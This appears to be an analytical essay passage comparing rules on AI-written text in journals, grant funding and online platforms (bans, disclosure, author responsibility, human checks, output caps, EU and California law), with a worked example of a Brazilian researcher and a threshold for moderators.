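Few journals ban AI completely. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found only 27 that prohibited authors from using AI. Partial bans are more common. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84 journals with AI guidelines, of which 64 let authors write with AI and 38 prohibit AI-generated content. At least 18 journals therefore do both, so their authors have to guess where help with writing ends and generating content begins.

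A ban makes most sense where the reader wants a particular person's thinking. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain why two medical journals, the *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, let authors but not reviewers use AI. The journals worry about confidentiality, and they want the reviewer's own opinion because they could get a model's opinion themselves. The second reason also applies to a student's essay. Stack Overflow's ban was instead meant to protect volunteers' time.

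The main objection to a ban is that it mostly stops people who obey rules. He and Bu found that AI text spread just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. That is weak evidence about bans, because nearly all of the journals with policies asked only for disclosure, and the method could not distinguish text polished with AI from text written by it. But the detectors an editor would use to enforce a ban cannot reliably make that distinction either.

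A ban also burdens some people much more than others. He and Bu found that AI text grew fastest in papers from non-English-speaking countries. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of 633 articles in an eye-research journal, found 28 whose authors had disclosed AI help with writing. In those articles, 37% of first authors' affiliations were in mainly English-speaking countries, compared with 60% in the rest. AI can also help disabled writers, such as a person with dyslexia who uses a model to correct their spelling, but these studies did not record disability. An exemption for disabled authors would help only those willing to tell an editor about their disability.

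### Requiring disclosure

The most common rule is that authors must disclose their use of AI. In He and Bu's sample, 3,556 journals required this in January 2025, and nearly 800 more did by October. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to say which stages of their work involved AI, according to *Where do I submit my next paper?*. Readers who learn that a model sorted the interview data, for example, know to look for mistakes there. Under a disclosure rule, editors also don't have to guess from a paper's style whether its author used AI.

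Authors seem to disclose AI use more often when they are asked directly. He and Bu found disclosures in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%. In engineering, the share reached 3.7% in 2025, and according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), most of these disclosures came from Elsevier journals, which ask for a separate declaration. After the BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Of the authors who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing.

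Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. ICLR made an AI-use section compulsory for 2027. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) then sampled 160 submissions at random and found none whose authors reported using no AI. AI use was also growing, so the new section may not explain the whole increase.

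Elsewhere, disclosure is much rarer than use. He and Bu estimate that for every paper that disclosed AI use in early 2025, about 40 showed statistical signs of it. The ratio is rough, because it divides an estimate of the proportion of AI text by a count of papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* also found signs that some authors were hiding their use, and argues that publishers should make disclosure mandatory.

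#### Statements and detectors disagree

An editor would be wrong to treat a detector flag without a disclosure statement as proof of concealment. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared detector flags with disclosure statements in economics working papers. A style detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. Most economists who disclosed AI use had used it on data or code, which leaves no trace in the prose. A flagged paper without a statement could be a false positive, or its author may have thought light editing too minor to mention.

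Disclosure statements leave out much of what readers want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists when disclosure was necessary. They usually considered it necessary when AI had proposed hypotheses, developed theory or generated data, but rarely when it had edited a paper for readability. They also expected authors to accept responsibility for the work. Yet polishing was among the uses authors disclosed most often, and 98% of statements at one conference and 77% at another contained no declaration of responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for some tasks and optional for others.

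#### The price of honesty

The strongest objection to disclosure rules is that they punish honest authors. Leysen and colleagues cite experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use, and readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. But machine-learning experts who knew whether an abstract was human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated rated all three versions higher than experts who had to guess did, and most often preferred the AI-edited one.

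Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers react to disclosed AI use. They changed only the AI-use statement in 150 of the ICLR papers and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems. None of the systems gave significantly different ratings when the authors reported help with writing, coding or research than when they reported no AI use. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step.

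Nobody seems to have tested whether a statement disclosing AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. Even a small penalty could discourage disclosure. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, disclosure would lower this to 25%, and the journal rejects any paper whose authors it catches hiding AI use. An author who cares only about acceptance would do better to stay silent if the chance of being caught were below one in six. Jackson and colleagues say there should be no "penalty" for authors who use AI. If reviewers followed that, even a tiny chance of being caught would make disclosure worthwhile.

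### Holding the named author responsible

The ICMJE and COPE, the publication ethics committee, say that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The human authors answer for everything in the paper, including whatever a model produced. Both bodies also require authors to disclose their use of AI. A policy based only on the authors' responsibility would drop that requirement and treat a model like a spellchecker or a hired copy-editor.

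Holding authors responsible for the content of their papers lets editors judge them on things they can check. An invented reference is the author's fault whether it came from a chatbot, a paper mill or a careless student. arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked model output follows a similar principle. This approach also leaves authors free to choose their tools, so people who need help with English can still use AI.

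Holding people responsible for what they sign has limits, because anyone can sign and the rule has no effect until somebody finds a mistake. Suppose readers expose 5% of fabricated papers. Somebody who publishes 40 of them has an 87% chance of being caught at least once, though other researchers may rely on the papers for years first. If a paper mill sells the same 40 papers to 40 different people, each buyer has only a 5% chance of being caught. The rule therefore deters one reckless, prolific author more than it deters many people who each buy a single paper. It does little to deter the owner of an anonymous social media account, who can abandon it and open another.

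### Asking only for a person

Reddit and X ask some account owners to show that a human is present, but otherwise largely leave AI-written text alone. According to Biometric Update, Reddit defends this by saying that people posted rubbish long before AI and that its voting and moderation can deal with it. Checking for a human can also preserve anonymity, which matters to a whistleblower or someone asking about an illness. An honest person flagged for posting too much can pass the check in seconds.

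But the typists posing as a retired nurse would pass these checks too. The checks can also exclude people, such as a paralysed person who can't wave at a camera or someone whose old phone has no passkey. Journal editors rarely doubt that a person is present, so they would learn almost nothing from the check.

### Capping everyone's output

Since its 25 September 2025 deadline, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has limited each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. Applications for training and conference grants do not count towards the limit. NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

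Like the caps at Amazon and arXiv, the NIH cap saves reviewers' time without accusing anybody. The main objection is that it ignores quality. It can prevent a productive laboratory from submitting several good applications, and it does nothing to improve the six that a careless applicant still sends. That applicant can persuade colleagues to lead the others. The NIH also refuses to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original, though its notice does not define "substantially", and says it uses detection software. If it finds AI use after making an award, it may make a misconduct referral, withhold money or end the grant. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says the university's investigators must certify that their applications meet the NIH's originality standard.

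Investigators run little risk of accidentally breaking the policy's limit of six, but nobody can be sure how a detector will score a section that a model polished.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user clear and specific reasons and say whether it used automated means. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. Providers that moderate content must also regularly publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Small companies are exempt from many of these duties.

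The duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is meant to cover spam from bots and fake accounts, so a platform that mistakes a busy shopkeeper for a spammer might think it owes no explanation. The reporting duty also doesn't require separate error rates for the most active users, so the overall rate can be low even if the rule is often wrong about them.

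The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The companies behind generative systems must mark their output so that software can recognise it. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, says that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it.

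That labelling duty has an exemption close to the responsibility position. It applies when a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) require the review to examine the substance and include fact-checking. A spelling check is not enough, and the exemption lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

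The marking duty has its own exemption for standard editing. The European Commission's (2026) examples are grammar correction, light polishing, translation, and assistive technology that lets a disabled person communicate without changing their meaning. The exemption does not cover paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning. Companies may still mark edited text voluntarily, so a mark would not prove that a model wrote a paper.

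California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, so neither the man who pastes in chatbot replies about cycle lanes nor the typists behind the invented nurse are running one. The bakery's agent would fall under the law if the owner used it to deceive customers into buying bread by making them think it was a person.

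### One researcher, ten papers

A materials scientist in Brazil whose first language is Portuguese might post ten papers on arXiv in a year. She runs her own experiments, drafts the papers in English, has a model correct the language and checks every change. The ideas and results are hers, and she posts every paper herself under her own name.

Under a ban, she would almost certainly be caught. Pangram flagged 64% of the lightly edited abstracts in the test. At that rate it would flag about six of her ten papers, and the chance that all ten would pass is about one in 27,000 if the errors are independent. An editor would learn nothing about her results from the flags. She would have to pay a human editor, publish less polished prose or hide her use of AI.

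A disclosure rule would require an author to add two sentences, such as "I used a language model to correct grammar. I checked every change and take responsibility for the text." AI reviewers probably would not mark her down for this, though human reviewers might. If editors held authors responsible for their text but did not require disclosure, she could leave the statement out, but she would have to answer for any number that the model changed without her noticing. A check for human presence would take her a few seconds.

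With ten papers a year, she could also exceed arXiv's cap of two a month, even though it allows 24 a year, because papers are not finished at regular intervals. If each paper is equally likely to be ready in any month, there is a 48% chance that at least three will be ready in the same month. She would then have to wait a few weeks or ask a co-author to upload the extra paper. A cap of six a year, like the NIH's limit on applications, would delay four of her papers until the next year.

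Compare her with a man who buys ten fabricated papers from a paper mill and posts them under his own name:

| Rule | Materials scientist | Buyer of fabricated papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine text | Detector flags about six papers | Few flags if the mill uses a good humanizer |
| Disclosure | Adds two sentences | Says nothing |
| Responsible author | Can show her data | Has no real data to show |
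| Proof of presence | Passes | Passes |
| Cap of two a month | May wait a few weeks | May wait a few weeks |

Only the rule that makes authors answer for their work favors the right one of the two, and only if somebody asks for the data. The cap applies equally to both, but it limits how many papers a moderator must check, which leaves more time to ask for data.

### From a query to a ban

The strength of evidence needed to act against an account depends on the harm a mistake would do. If B is the benefit of acting against an automated account, H is the harm of mistakenly acting against a person, and p is the chance that the account is automated, then acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H / (H + B).

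If wrongly banning a person does nine times as much harm as banning a bot does good, a moderator should be at least 90% sure that an account is a bot before banning it. If wrongly sending a person a polite question does only a quarter as much harm as questioning a bot does good, being 20% sure is enough to send one. The rule from the earlier example, whose flags were right 35% of the time, would justify the question but not the ban.

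High volume alone is a reason to set a limit for everyone or to move a prolific author's submissions further back in the queue. If the wording also looks suspicious, a moderator can send a private query. Long and Huang recommend that public notices about prolific accounts state the period they cover and show examples of the repeated text. A private query should do the same so that the author has something specific to answer, such as "these three paragraphs match your paper from March" rather than "your paper appears to be AI-generated."

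An account that ignores the query, or fails a check unrelated to volume and style, may deserve a temporary restriction while a person reviews it. A ban should require direct evidence of a breach, such as invented references, a chatbot's remark to its user left in the text, hidden phrases that a reviewer could only have got from a model, or two long comments posted within a thousandth of a second of each other where the rules forbid automated posting. The evidence must also match the rule. A chatbot's remark left in a paper proves that a model was involved and that nobody read the text carefully, but not that the experiment never took place.

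In an emergency, such as an account posting scam links every second, a platform may be justified in pausing the account before investigating. The pause should end automatically unless a person confirms it, so that a faulty rule doesn't lock people out for months.

### What an accused author can show

If an editor doubts that the research took place, the author can offer raw data and laboratory records for others to examine. If the question is who wrote the text, dated drafts can show how the argument developed. The materials scientist could show her own English draft beside the corrected one, or the chat in which she asked only for grammar corrections. Someone suspected of automated posting could ask the platform to check its records for the use of scheduling tools.

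Version history, the record that many writing programs keep of each change, is harder to fake than a few drafts. It can show a paper growing over weeks, with false starts and corrections. But software can imitate typing, and honest people produce odd histories. Someone who pastes a paper from a plain text program into a journal's template, or imports the transcript of a dictated chapter, will appear to have written 5,000 words in a second. Drafts from years ago may no longer exist, so missing drafts should count for little.

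These records also show much more than who wrote a text. A version history can show when a person works, what they deleted and what their co-authors said about a rival. A chat log may contain unpublished ideas or a patient's details, and the use of dictation software may reveal a disability. If editors routinely asked for such records, careful authors would have to keep everything they typed in case somebody doubted them later.

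An editor can reduce this burden by telling the author what needs explaining and letting them choose how to show it. The author might share a screen for ten minutes instead of handing over the file, remove other people's comments before sending it, or answer questions about the paper in person. Confidential data can go to one independent reader who reports only whether it supports the results. The journal should delete whatever it receives once the case and any appeal are over, and it should not treat a refusal to hand over private chats as an admission.
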